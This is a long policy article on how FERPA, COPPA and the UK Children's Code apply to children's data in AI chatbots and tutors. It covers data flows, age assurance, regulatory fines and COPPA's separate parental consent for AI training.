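# Children's and student privacy laws as models for regulating AI data flows

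## The three laws and how a child's data moves through an AI service

Much of children's privacy law in the United States and the United Kingdom rests on three regimes. In the US, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers school records, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers data that online services collect from children under 13. In the UK, the Age Appropriate Design Code, better known as the Children's Code, covers how companies design online services that children are likely to use. All three predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and all three now apply to products like it.

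Those products are forms of generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request. Most of the ones children use run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Anyone drafting rules on what AI companies may do with personal data can draw on long experience with the three older laws, some of it disappointing, to decide which parts have worked well enough to copy.

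### FERPA, COPPA and the Children's Code

President Gerald Ford signed FERPA in August 1974, and it took effect that November. It is also called the Buckley Amendment, after its main sponsor, Senator James Buckley of New York. According to the Education Department's *Legislative History of Major FERPA Provisions*, it began as an amendment on the Senate floor, and no committee considered it. According to an older Congressional Research Service overview, *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*, the law responded to parents' worries about privacy and to many parents' belief that they had a right to know what information schools were using to make decisions about their children.

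FERPA binds schools, school districts and colleges that receive money from the US Department of Education, but it does not directly bind technology companies. According to a 2026 Congressional Research Service report, parents may see their child's education records, and the school needs their written consent to release them. An education record is one that relates directly to a student and that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains. The consent rule has many exceptions. The school official exception, for example, lets a school share records with a vendor that does the school's work under its direct control. FERPA has no minimum age, and the parents' rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering college. Families cannot sue under FERPA. The Education Department's Student Privacy Policy Office investigates complaints, and the department can ultimately cut off a school's federal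 funds. The department has set up a partnership with the Justice Department to investigate privacy violations, though K-12 Dive, an education news outlet, reported in June 2026 that the Education Department still makes the final decisions in the office's cases.

COPPA dates from 1998, when commercial websites had begun asking children for personal details without their parents' knowledge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, turned the Act into detailed duties in the COPPA Rule, which took effect in April 2000. The Rule applies to operators, the companies that run a website, app or online service and are responsible for the data it collects. An operator must comply if its service is directed to children under 13, or if it actually knows that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. It must notify parents and obtain verifiable parental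 consent, using a method reasonably designed to ensure that the person agreeing is the child's parent. Parents can review the data the operator holds, have it deleted and refuse further collection. An operator may not require more data from a child to join a game or other activity than the activity reasonably needs. The Federal Trade Commission (2025) amended the Rule again, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The FTC enforces COPPA, and state attorneys general can also bring cases.

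The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued the Children's Code two decades later, in 2020, to address a different concern, that children spend much of their time on services that were not built for them. Companies had until September 2021 to conform. The Code's 15 standards cover matters such as default settings, data minimisation and profiling. They apply to commercial online services likely to be accessed by anyone under 18, including services aimed at adults. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (Addae, Rogachova et al., 2026) describes the Code as a statutory code of practice under the Data Protection Act 2018, enforceable although it is not itself a statute. The ICO brings cases under data protection law and takes the Code into account when it decides whether a company has broken that law.

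### How many children use generative AI

The best-known European figure comes from *European Children's Use and Understanding of Generative AI*, by the research network EU Kids Online (2026). The network surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 between April and November 2025, mostly through schools. It found that 72% had used generative AI for at least one of eight listed activities in the month before the survey, as had 62% of 11- and 12-year-olds.

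That survey covered 17 countries. *ChildAI-Gov* (Sigalapalli, Liang and Crivellaro, 2026) gives the number as twenty, which is the count for the whole project. In the other three countries (Germany, Latvia and the UK), the researchers interviewed teenagers but ran no survey, so the 72% includes no British children. Excluding the Czech Republic, national figures ranged from 40% in Ireland to 94% in Austria. The Czech figure looks wrong because it is 100% for every age group, both sexes and every income level. Leaving it out would lower the average by about two points. Later in 2026, EU Kids Online (2026) published its full comparative study of 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries. About two-thirds regularly used AI tools, and only 30% trusted companies to protect their privacy.

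For *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026), Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, tracked 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each on their phones, tablets and computers, so the results do not depend on what children remember or admit. Of the 10- to 12-year-olds, 54% visited a standalone AI service and 35% visited ChatGPT. Ofcom counted any visit longer than a second, even one that stopped at a log-in page, so some of the children counted never asked a chatbot anything. It could not count AI built into other services, such as Snapchat's My AI, or anything done on devices that stay at school. The average ChatGPT visitor spent about an hour there over the month, while the quarter who used it least spent less than a minute. In a separate survey that Ofcom summarised in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), 11% of children aged 8 to 17 had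 used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend".

The US numbers are similar. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Among the 9- to 12-year-olds, 58% had used an AI chatbot and 31% had used an AI learning tool. These studies measure somewhat different things, and their percentages will date quickly, but they all show that use is already common among children under 13, the group COPPA protects.

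### One pupil and two products

A hypothetical 12-year-old in a US public school district uses two chatbots. The first is a homework tutor that the district has licensed from an education technology company. That company pays another firm, the model provider, for access to the language model that writes the tutor's replies. The second is a general-purpose chatbot that she uses at home on her own phone. Its terms exclude anyone under 13, but when the sign-up page asked for her year of birth, she chose one that made her 14.

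She is a fairly ordinary case. Among the 9- to 12-year-olds in Common Sense Media's survey who used AI, 47% did so on a school device and 64% on their own device. The age limit is ordinary too. Axios' *Study zeroes in on AI's youngest users* (2025) listed a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta AI, and 18 for Anthropic's Claude. The details below are invented, but they specify the facts that tend to determine how the law applies.

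| | Homework tutor | Home chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed to the terms | The school district | The girl herself |
| What her parents know | The district sent a general notice about classroom software | Nothing |
| Who runs the model | A separate model provider, which has no contract with the district | The chatbot company |
| Who reads flagged chats | Tutor company staff, who may alert a school counselor | The chatbot company's staff or contractors |
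| Use in training | The contract permits use "to improve the service" | On, unless the user switches it off |
| Deletion | The tutor company must delete when the contract ends | The user can delete a chat or the account |

FERPA is relevant to the tutor because the district handed over student records. COPPA may be relevant to both products. The Children's Code does not apply in her district, so the UK example is a British pupil of the same age using the same two products.

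### The path of the data

Privacy policies are a poor guide to where a child's words go. Sigalapalli and colleagues ran 57 policies, mostly from education technology companies, through an automated screening tool. It rated none of them fully compliant with four frameworks on children's rights and AI, though a screening score is not a legal finding. Their comparison with an earlier expert audit of two classroom tools is more useful here. About two-thirds of the experts' findings rested on evidence outside the policy text, such as actual data flows and how the products behaved in use.

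The data's path starts with an account. The district sends the tutor company its class lists, so the company has the girl's name, school email address, grade and teacher before she types anything. The home chatbot has her email address and a false birth year. Both services also collect technical identifiers such as the device's internet address. Asking for a birth year is a weak form of age assurance, the general term for any method of establishing a user's age. Legislators in 1998 would have recognised all of this, since websites were already asking children to register. Now, a child may also reach an AI service without registering for it. A 15-year-old in Serbia told EU Kids Online's interviewers that she first encountered AI when it appeared in Snapchat, without her having to install anything.

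The child then sends a prompt, which is the message she types or speaks and any file she attaches, such as a photo of a worksheet with her name and a teacher's comment on it. The company that designs a registration form knows roughly what children will enter in each box, but they can put anything in a chat box. Of the 9- to 12-year-olds in Common Sense Media's survey who used AI, 42% had asked it about their health or body and 29% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. Children also wrote freely in email and chat rooms in the 1990s, but they were writing to other people. With an AI service, the software itself replies and asks the next question, and Addae and colleagues warn that a system designed to seem friendly can lead children to share more than they otherwise would.

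A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the application stores the conversation's earlier messages and resends them with each new one. Many products add a longer memory by using software to pick out facts that seem useful, such as "is in seventh grade" or "finds fractions hard", save them, and add them to later prompts. The software may also convert old conversations into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, so that it can search for relevant ones. The systems that FERPA and COPPA were written for had no counterpart to notes that a program generates from a private conversation for later use, although schools have always kept notes on pupils and advertisers were profiling internet users long before 2020.

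In the tutor's case, the data now leaves the company the district chose. The tutor company's server sends the model provider its own instructions to the model, the stored memory, the recent conversation and the new question. The provider runs the model, often on computers it rents from a cloud company, and returns the answer. Many districts kept their records on a vendor's machines before chatbots. The new part is a second company behind the vendor that receives a child's words at every turn because the product cannot work otherwise. The home chatbot does not involve this transfer, since one company runs both the product and the model.

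The model writes its answer a fragment at a time, predicting each one from the package it received and from its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. The answer can itself be personal data. A tutor that tells a teacher "she may have a reading difficulty" has produced a statement about the girl that neither she nor the school supplied, and it may be wrong. Models can also memorise details from their training data and reveal them to someone else, which Addae and colleagues list among the risks specific to this technology. Databases in 1974 and 1998 returned what somebody had entered, or a calculation from it. By 2020 the ICO was dealing with services that inferred children's interests from their behaviour, so the Code's drafters were familiar with inference, but not with services that wrote fluent new sentences about a particular child.

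Meanwhile, other software checks the conversation for signs of self-harm, sexual content, violence or attempts to misuse the product. When it flags something, an employee or contractor may read the exchange, and a school product may alert a counselor. There is good reason for these checks, since 17% of the young chatbot users in Common Sense Media's survey said a chatbot had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age. But the checks also reduce privacy, because they create extra copies and let other people read conversations, and the conversations they flag are likely to be the most sensitive ones. Moderators were already watching children's chat rooms around 2000, but routine scanning of conversations that seem private to the child is newer.

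The tutor company keeps a record of each exchange to fix faults and answer complaints, the model provider may keep its own to detect abuse, and backups duplicate both. A traditional web log mostly recorded which pages a visitor opened and when, but a chatbot's log can hold the conversation itself. Such logs are quite different from the records the Supreme Court had in mind in 2002, when it decided in *Owasso v. Falvo* that pupils grading each other's papers did not breach FERPA. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Court's description of a maintained record as one kept "in a filing cabinet in a records room".

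Some of these conversations may then go into training. The company selects exchanges, perhaps strips out names, and often has people or another model rate the answers. A training program then repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's parameters so that answers like the good ones become more likely. What the girl wrote has now helped to shape a product that strangers use. Of all the steps, this one is furthest from what legislators were considering in 1974 or 1998. By 2020 companies were training recommendation systems on users' behaviour, but those systems ranked videos and posts and could not repeat a user's sentences to someone else. When Common Sense Media asked children whether chatbots might use what they are told for training, 71% said this was true, though only 24% were definite. Children who know about it cannot always prevent it. Most of the teenagers whom EU Kids Online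 interviewed used free versions, which the researchers note gave them fewer settings for securing their data.

Deletion is the last step, and it is harder than it looks to the user. When the girl deletes a chat at home, it disappears from her screen, but the company still has to find and delete the same words in its logs, backups, memory store and any file that a reviewer opened. For the tutor, the model provider has to do the same, on instructions from a company the girl may never have heard of. When Congress passed COPPA, deleting a row from a database was routine. Addae and colleagues point out that data in these applications may instead be spread across embeddings, temporary caches and the model's parameters. The parameters contain no entry under her name to erase, so the company would have to retrain the model without her conversations to remove her influence with certainty.

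## How each law decides that a child is protected

FERPA has no age test. It covers the records that the girl's district gave the homework tutor, and would still cover them if she were 7 or 17, but it does not apply to the home chatbot, which has no connection to her school.

COPPA and the Children's Code both depend on age, but they differ in how much a company has to find out about its users. COPPA applies if a service is aimed at children or the company actually knows that a user is a child. The Code applies if children are likely to use the service, even if the company doesn't know that they do.

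### COPPA: the intended audience and what the company knows

A service is "directed to children" if it is aimed at under-13s, which the FTC judges from factors including subject matter, visual style, animated characters, music, celebrities who appeal to children, advertising, and reliable evidence about who the users are. The 2025 amendments added the company's marketing plans, what it tells other businesses about its audience, user reviews, and the ages of users on similar services. An operator whose main audience is children must treat every user as a child, whatever birth date the user gives.

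Some services appeal to children under these factors, but children are not their main audience. The Rule calls these mixed-audience services, and a family games site is a typical example. The operator may ask each visitor's age before collecting anything else and apply COPPA only to those under 13. The question has to be neutral, so the form cannot default to an adult birth year or encourage children to lie.

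A service that is not directed to children is a general-audience service, and COPPA applies to it only if the operator has actual knowledge that a particular user is under 13. The operator does not have to ask users their age, but if it does, it can generally rely on their answers.

The homework tutor is plainly directed to children, but the home chatbot probably is not, because it drafts emails, writes code and suggests recipes, mostly for adults. Common Sense Media found that 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot, but the FTC would look at the share of this chatbot's users who are children, which could be small even if they numbered in the millions. On these facts, COPPA does not protect the girl, because the chatbot is a general-audience service, she gave a birth year that made her 14, and the company has no actual knowledge that she is 12.

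The company would have actual knowledge if the girl had given her real birth year, or if her mother had written to it. The case is harder if she types "I'm in seventh grade" and the chatbot's memory feature saves it. The FTC's guidance on the COPPA Rule addresses a similar situation on message boards. A company may not have actual knowledge if nobody there is aware that a child has posted her age, but it may if it monitors posts or if someone responsible is alerted to one. An employee who opens a flagged chat and reads the girl's age has surely learned it. It is much less clear whether a company "knows" a fact that only its software has recorded, and this question will come up often with chatbots because children ask them about school.

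The FTC's case against YouTube limits how far a company can rely on calling itself a general-audience service. In September 2019, Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million, with $136 million going to the FTC and $34 million to New York State. YouTube had tracked viewers of children's channels without parental consent and used the data for targeted advertising. It told one advertising company that it had no users under 13 and so did not need to comply with COPPA, but it promoted itself to the toy makers Mattel and Hasbro as a leading way to reach young children. The FTC and New York treated each children's channel as a service directed to children. YouTube was liable because it knew it was collecting data from those channels' viewers, even if it did not know any individual viewer's age.

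As part of the settlement, YouTube built a system that lets channel owners label videos as made for children and switches off targeted advertising on those videos. According to the FTC's complaint against Disney, the company set a default label for each channel and did not check individual videos, so some children's videos went up as "not made for kids". In 2020 YouTube told Disney that it had relabelled more than 300 of them, including clips from *Frozen* and *Toy Story*, but Disney kept its policy. YouTube continued to collect data from children who watched mislabelled videos and to show them targeted advertisements, from which Disney earned money. Disney agreed in September 2025 to pay $10 million, and a court entered the order that December. Disney must now review the label on each video unless YouTube begins to establish the ages of all its users.

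Both cases depended on content that someone could classify. A general-purpose chatbot has no channels to classify, and a six-year-old and her father might use the same account, she for a bedtime story and he for a tax letter. COPPA can apply to part of a service, so a cartoon companion inside a general chatbot could count as directed to children, but it would be difficult to show the same of the plain text box the girl uses.

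### The Children's Code: likely users

The Code's test is whether under-18s are likely to access a service, a standard that comes from the Data Protection Act (ICO, *Penalty Notice to MediaLab.AI, Inc*, 2026). The ICO takes "likely" to mean more probable than not, and it considers what the service offers, how much it appeals to children and what stops them from accessing it.

The Code clearly covers the British girl's home chatbot, since Ofcom's tracking found that 35% of 10- to 12-year-olds had visited ChatGPT within four weeks. Her false birth year, which makes her 14, doesn't change this because 14-year-olds are also children under the Code.

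UK law has a second threshold at 13. Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the main UK law on personal data, a company needs one of six lawful bases, such as consent, to use anyone's data. If a company relies on consent and offers an online service directly to a child under 13, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to verify that a parent has done so. The ICO considers a service to be offered directly to children if it has no age limit or if its age limit admits anyone under 18. This includes a chatbot with a minimum age of 13 but not one for adults only, although the ICO may look for evidence that the company enforces the limit.

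### MediaLab and Reddit

The ICO's two fines of February 2026 show how these rules apply when a company does not know who its users are. MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur, did not ask users their age. Imgur's terms said the site was not meant for children under 13, but also said parents should let younger children use it only under supervision. When the ICO asked how many underage accounts had been removed in the previous year, MediaLab answered "None". ICO staff found potentially harmful images that anyone could open, even with the site's mature-content setting off.

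MediaLab could not tell the ICO how many children used Imgur. Under COPPA, that lack of knowledge would have helped a general-audience service. The ICO instead used Ofcom's surveys and population statistics to estimate that Imgur had between 46,000 and 96,000 UK users under 13 from 2021 to 2023. MediaLab said it relied on consent and pointed to a pop-up shown when users registered. But it had never tried to obtain parents' consent, so it had no lawful basis for using these children's data.

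The ICO fined MediaLab £247,590, made up of £165,375 for using the data unlawfully and £82,215 for failing to carry out an impact assessment, the written analysis of risks that UK law requires in advance. The ICO had first proposed £393,000. The ICO's *Imgur owner MediaLab fined over children’s privacy failures* (2026) lists MediaLab's acceptance of the provisional findings among the factors considered in setting the fine. MediaLab had already blocked access to Imgur for everyone in the UK, children and adults, on September 30, 2025.

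The discussion site Reddit had a clearer rule excluding under-13s in its terms, but it had no measures to check users' ages until July 2025. The ICO fined it £14,472,500, again for using under-13s' data without a lawful basis and for failing to assess the risks to children. Reddit had not carried out such an assessment before January 2025. According to MLex's *Reddit's £14.5m UK privacy fine was cut by almost a fifth* (2026), the fine would have been £17.6 million if the ICO had not revised parts of its own assessment after hearing from the company.

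Reddit defended its use of the data on three grounds. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in *An analysis of the ICO’s Reddit decision and Ofcom’s comparable powers*, explains why the ICO rejected them all:

- **Consent.** Reddit asked users to accept advertising and analytics cookies, but did not make sure that a parent had agreed on behalf of a child under 13.
- **Contract.** A company may use data that it needs to perform a contract with the user. Reddit did not offer its service to under-13s, so there was no offer for them to accept and no valid contract.
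- **Legitimate interests.** A company may use data for its own reasonable purposes unless the user's interests outweigh them. The law gives children's interests particular protection, and the ICO decided that Reddit could not pass the test.

The ICO's reasoning about contracts should worry chatbot companies, many of which also set a minimum age of 13. Under that reasoning, a company that does not enforce its age limit is worse off for having one, because it cannot use the contract as a lawful basis for processing the data of children who get in anyway.

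In July 2025 Reddit began verifying age for mature content and asking new users to declare their age. In ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children’s privacy failures* (2026), the regulator warned that self-declaration is easy to bypass, and the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, said it was not enough "when children may be at risk". Addleshaw Goddard cites a 2025 review by an international network of privacy regulators that supports this warning. The reviewers examined almost 900 websites and apps used by children and got past the age checks on 72% of them, most often where the check was self-declaration. The reviewers were adults, so the figure does not show how many children lie about their age, but a 12-year-old could easily pick a different birth year from a menu.

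The ICO allows self-declaration in some cases. Companies can either check ages, using a method that must match the risk, or apply the Code's full protections to every user. If a company sets a minimum age, however, the ICO expects it to enforce that age with robust checks.

Reddit appealed on April 1, 2026, and the tribunal had listed a hearing for March 2027. On December 4 the ICO announced that Reddit had withdrawn, so the fine is final and payable in full, as Wraight reported in *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn* (2026). Reddit said it still disagreed with the decision, according to Smalley's *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine* (2026). TikTok's £12.7 million fine over under-13s also stands, because TikTok dropped its appeal in September, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026). Because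 Reddit withdrew, the tribunal will not rule on the ICO's reasoning in that case, and a chatbot company could still argue that the ICO has misread the law.

For now, a false birth year entered by a child gives a chatbot company a good defense against a COPPA claim in the US, but in the UK it is evidence that the company relied on an age check that a child could easily defeat.

### Italy's cases against Replika and ChatGPT

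MediaLab and Reddit ran conventional websites. The clearest European cases on age checks in generative AI come from Italy, where the data protection authority, the Garante, acted against two chatbots in early 2023. It applied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), from which the UK version derives.

Replika is a chatbot made by Luka, a US company, that lets users create and talk to a virtual friend, partner or mentor. In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop using Italians' data, in part because Replika had no age check and did not block users even when they said they were minors. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million after finding that it had not identified a lawful basis for its use of data and had not checked ages, although it claimed to exclude minors. The Garante also found the age checks that Luka had since introduced deficient. It is unclear whether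 Luka has challenged the fine in court.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that fined OpenAI, traces the ChatGPT case to a software fault on March 20, 2023, that showed some users the titles of other people's chats. The Garante investigated and found that OpenAI offered ChatGPT to people over 13 but had no filter to check their age. On March 30 it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop using Italians' data. In April it agreed to lift the order on conditions, two of which were about age. OpenAI had to immediately add an age gate based on the age users declared, and it had to submit a plan for real age verification by the end of May and put it into effect by the end of September.

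The age gate asked new users for their date of birth and turned away those under 13. Users aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent had consented. In September OpenAI proposed having Yoti, a British age-checking company, verify users' ages. Users could register an identity document and photo in Yoti's app, scan a document and take a matching selfie, or let Yoti's software estimate their age from a selfie alone. Yoti promised not to pass any of the data to OpenAI.

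The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 on several charges, including missing age checks, the lack of a lawful basis for training its models and a failure to report the March fault. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026, ruling that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction when it imposed the fine. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for its activities across the EU. Ireland's regulator had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on February 15, 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante notified OpenAI of the charges. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the court held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland.

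The court did not decide whether OpenAI should have checked ages. The law firm ADVANT Nctm writes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the charges remain open and will presumably go to the Irish regulator. The judgment would help Luka only if Luka also acquired a recognised EU base before the Garante's final decision. The Garante's first order still led OpenAI to add an age gate to ChatGPT within weeks, long before the fine.

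### What age checks cost, and how well they work

All these cases push companies towards stronger age assurance, but a company cannot find the children among its users without checking the adults too. When the ICO fined Reddit, the company argued that the regulator's reading would force it to collect more private information from users, as Figueiredo reported in *Reddit to appeal UK fine of £14.5m for unlawful processing* (2026). For example, Reddit's age check for mature content uses a contractor called Persona, which examines a selfie or a photo of an identity document, according to the IET's *Reddit fined £14m for failing to protect UK children’s data*.

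In the US, the law was also an obstacle to checking ages. A selfie of a 12-year-old is personal information under COPPA, so a company that collected one to check her age could break the law before it knew how old she was. Companies also had little incentive to check, because learning that a user was a child would give them the actual knowledge that triggers COPPA's duties. IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices* quotes Yoti's policy chief, who calls this the "actual knowledge" paradox.

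The FTC responded on February 25, 2026, with a policy statement. It promised not to bring COPPA cases against general-audience and mixed-audience services that collect personal information without parental consent solely to determine a user's age. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission issued COPPA enforcement policy statement promoting adoption of age-verification* counts six conditions. The company must:

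- use and disclose the information only to determine age;
- keep it no longer than the check requires, and then delete it promptly;
- share it only with third parties that it has reason to believe will keep it secure, and get written assurances from them;
- tell parents and children clearly what the check collects;
- protect the information with reasonable security;
- take reasonable steps to choose a method that is likely to be accurate.

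The statement removes an obstacle to checking ages but does not require anyone to check them, so the home chatbot's company can go on accepting the girl's false birth year. The statement is also only a promise about the FTC's own enforcement, and the FTC can withdraw it. Mayer Brown's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Age Verification Technologies Under COPPA* (2026) notes that the FTC also intends to review the Rule on this point, which could make the exemption more secure. The ICO made a similar allowance in its findings against MediaLab, which excluded any use of data necessary to identify and remove under-13s.

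Leading chatbot companies had already begun to look at more than the birth date a user gives. In January 2026 OpenAI started using software to predict whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. The software considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and how its use changes over time. If the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies its settings for teenagers, which an adult can remove by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an identity-verification company. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025 and introduced its own age-prediction software alongside Persona's checks. Anthropic, whose minimum age is 18, uses software to flag users who say in a chat that they are minors.

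These systems are mainly built to separate teenagers from adults. The girl in the example has already told the chatbot that she is 14, so correctly predicting that she is under 18 won't change how it treats her. COPPA and the UK's parental consent rule depend on whether a child is under 13, which is much harder to predict.

In 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that Yoti's selfie tool, which estimates age from a face, had an average error of 1.79 years. If the errors follow a bell curve of that average size, centred on the true age, the tool would judge about 41% of children aged twelve and a half to be 13 or over. A company that wants to keep out under-18s can add a safety margin, for example by admitting only people who look at least 21. On the same assumptions, about 6% of those aged seventeen and a half would still get in, and about 59% of people aged twenty and a half would be turned away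 and have to show an identity document. That fallback mostly fails when the cutoff is 13, because few children that age carry an identity document.

Real age-estimation errors are less regular than a bell curve. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six systems that estimate age from faces. Accuracy had improved since its previous test in 2014, but errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. OpenAI published no error rate when it launched its behavioural system, so outsiders could not judge how many children it missed or how many adults it restricted.

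Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object to age checks themselves. They argue that the checks stop adults from reading and speaking anonymously, shut out people without identity documents, and create stores of faces and documents that attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had gained access to identity photos of about 70,000 users through a contractor. Many of those users had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age. Predicting age from behaviour avoids collecting documents at first, but it requires software to analyse how everyone uses the product, and people often tell a chatbot things they would not post on Reddit.

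Regulators reply that companies can check age without accumulating identity data. The FTC's conditions on use and deletion are meant to prevent such a buildup. An outside checker can also report an age result to the company without sharing the person's face or document, as Yoti proposed to do for ChatGPT. This answer is reasonable, but Discord's breach points to a remaining risk in the appeals process, where staff need to look at documents and contractors may keep them longer than intended.

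The ICO also says a company can skip the checks if it gives every user the protections of the Code. That could work well for users between 13 and 17, and would also benefit adults, but it does not fully solve the problem of the 12-year-old. If the chatbot relies on consent, the company still needs a parent's agreement for her, and it cannot seek that without knowing she is under 13. It might instead claim a legitimate interest and argue that strong protections for everyone tip the balance in its favour where Reddit's did not. Neither of the ICO's two decisions settles whether that argument would succeed.

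## Parental consent and the separate consent for AI training

COPPA relies mainly on a parent's permission. When a school district buys a homework tutor, the district can often consent in the parents' place. The parental consent procedure is therefore easier to follow if we change the example so that the company also sells the tutor directly to families, and the girl wants to use it over the summer.

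### From the notice to the right to refuse

The girl gives the company her mother's email address. The Rule lets the company collect the address without consent, but only to ask for consent, and the company must delete it if the mother does not answer within a reasonable time. The company sends the mother a direct notice, which must list the information it intends to collect from the girl and explain how it will use that information. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 2025 amendments, the notice must also identify the third parties that will receive the information, by name or specific category, and give the purpose of each disclosure. A fuller notice on the company's website must give both the names and the categories.

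Next, the company has to check that the person who answers is the girl's parent. It may use any method "reasonably calculated, in light of available technology" to establish this, and the Rule lists nine that qualify:

- The parent signs a form and returns it by post, fax or scan.
- The parent uses a credit card, debit card or online payment system that notifies the account holder of each transaction.
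- The parent calls a toll-free number and speaks to trained staff.
- The parent speaks to trained staff by video.
- The company checks the parent's government identity document against a database and then deletes it.
- The parent answers multiple-choice questions that would be too hard for a 12-year-old in the same household.
- Software compares the parent's photo identity document with a new picture of the parent's face, and trained staff confirm the match.
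- The parent consents by email, and the company confirms this with a second email, a letter or a phone call.
- The parent consents by text message, and the company confirms this with a second text, a letter or a phone call.

The 2025 amendments added the multiple-choice questions, the face match and the text message to the list, although the FTC had already approved the first two in 2013 and 2015. They also let companies use the card method without charging the card. Email and text are the most convenient methods, but a child can easily impersonate a parent with either, so the FTC allows them only for operators that do not disclose children's personal information to others. Safe harbor programs, which are FTC-approved industry schemes that supervise their members' compliance, can accept other methods that meet the general standard.

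The Rule also has nine exceptions to prior consent, but a children's chatbot with any memory will almost always need a parent's consent. Most of the exceptions are narrow, such as answering a child's one-time request by email or protecting a child's safety. Two are more relevant to chatbots. A company may collect a recording of a child's voice to respond to her request, if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording for nothing else and deletes it immediately afterwards. A company may also collect a persistent identifier, such as a cookie or a device number, if it collects nothing else under that exception and uses the identifier only to support the service's internal operations. What a child types about herself becomes personal information as soon as the company combines it with an identifier, so a chatbot that stores conversations under an account or a device number falls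 outside both exceptions.

Even after the girl's mother agrees, she has the right to review the data, refuse further use and have it deleted. The company must verify that she is the parent without making the process unduly burdensome. If she refuses further use, the company may usually close the account.

The right to review includes the girl's conversations with the chatbot. It is less clear whether the right includes notes the chatbot has generated about her, such as "finds fractions hard". A consumer group asked the FTC to confirm that COPPA covers inferences about a child. The FTC left its definition unchanged and ruled out only inferences drawn from sources other than the child. The chatbot's notes come from the girl's own words, so the company would have a weak case for withholding them.

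### What the amended rule requires

The separate consent for AI training comes from § 312.5(a)(2) of the Rule. The previous version already required operators to let a parent agree to the collection and use of a child's information without agreeing to its disclosure to third parties. The amended version exempts disclosures that are "integral to the website or online service" and requires operators to obtain "separate verifiable parental consent" for all others. According to Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)*, an operator could previously rely on a single consent for collection, use and disclosure.

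The Rule's text does not mention AI, and the law firm Davis Polk points out that the FTC has not defined "integral". The FTC addressed AI in the commentary it published with the amendments (2025 Federal Register, page 16950). It explained there that a disclosure is integral if it is necessary to provide the product or service the consumer is asking for. Disclosures for money or other consideration, for advertising, or "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral. The FTC made no exception for training that improves the child's own service or makes a model safer.

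The commentary also explains what counts as separate consent. The tutor company can ask the mother for both consents at once, or wait until the girl tries a feature that shares her data. Either way, the mother must agree to the disclosure by a distinct affirmative action, and the company may not mislead or pressure her into it. The FTC had proposed adding a sentence to the Rule to bar operators from making access depend on this second consent. It dropped the sentence because it believed the Rule had forbidden this since 1999 and that new wording might suggest otherwise. The mother should therefore be able to refuse the disclosure while her daughter keeps using the tutor.

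Companies must obey the Rule, but the commentary is only the FTC's interpretation of it. The commentary shows how the FTC is likely to enforce the Rule, though a court could disagree. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges should defer to an agency's reading of its own rule only if, among other conditions, the rule is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is reasonable. The FTC's position would probably survive in an ordinary case, since a model provider can answer a question about fractions without training its next model on the conversation. The position would be weaker against a company whose service depends on training, such as a speech tool that must adapt to the voice of a child with a speech impairment. The FTC could also revise its interpretation more easily than amend the Rule.

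### When the operator or the model provider does the training

The separate consent applies only when an operator discloses information to a third party, so the result depends on who trains the model.

Suppose first that the tutor company trains its own model on the girl's conversations. No third party receives them, so § 312.5(a)(2) does not apply. The company still needs the mother's ordinary consent and must disclose the training in its notice to her. But the consent rule does not entitle her to accept the tutoring and decline the training. If the company adds training after she has consented and the change is material, it must ask again. She can later refuse further use, but she risks losing the account. COPPA's retention limits still apply, and some laws forbid certain kinds of training even if a parent agrees.

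In the second case, the tutor company sends each prompt to an outside model provider, which uses the data only to return an answer. Under the Rule, a company that only supports the service's internal operations is not a third party. Those operations include activities needed to maintain the service's functioning or personalise its content, but whether writing the tutor's answers counts is debatable. If it does not, the provider is a third party, but the disclosure is integral to the service because the tutor cannot answer without it. Either way, the company does not need a separate consent.

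The provider's status still affects notice and verification. If it is a third party, the tutor company must identify it in the notices to parents. Giving it information also counts as disclosure under the Rule, even though the disclosure is integral to the service, so the company cannot verify the mother by email or text and must use a more demanding method.

The company needs the separate consent when the provider also uses the conversations to train its own general models. That other purpose makes the provider a third party, and the FTC does not consider disclosure for training integral to the service, so the mother has to agree to it specifically. If the contract lets the provider use data "to improve the service," the company would need to find out, before writing the notice, whether that means the tutor or the provider's own products.

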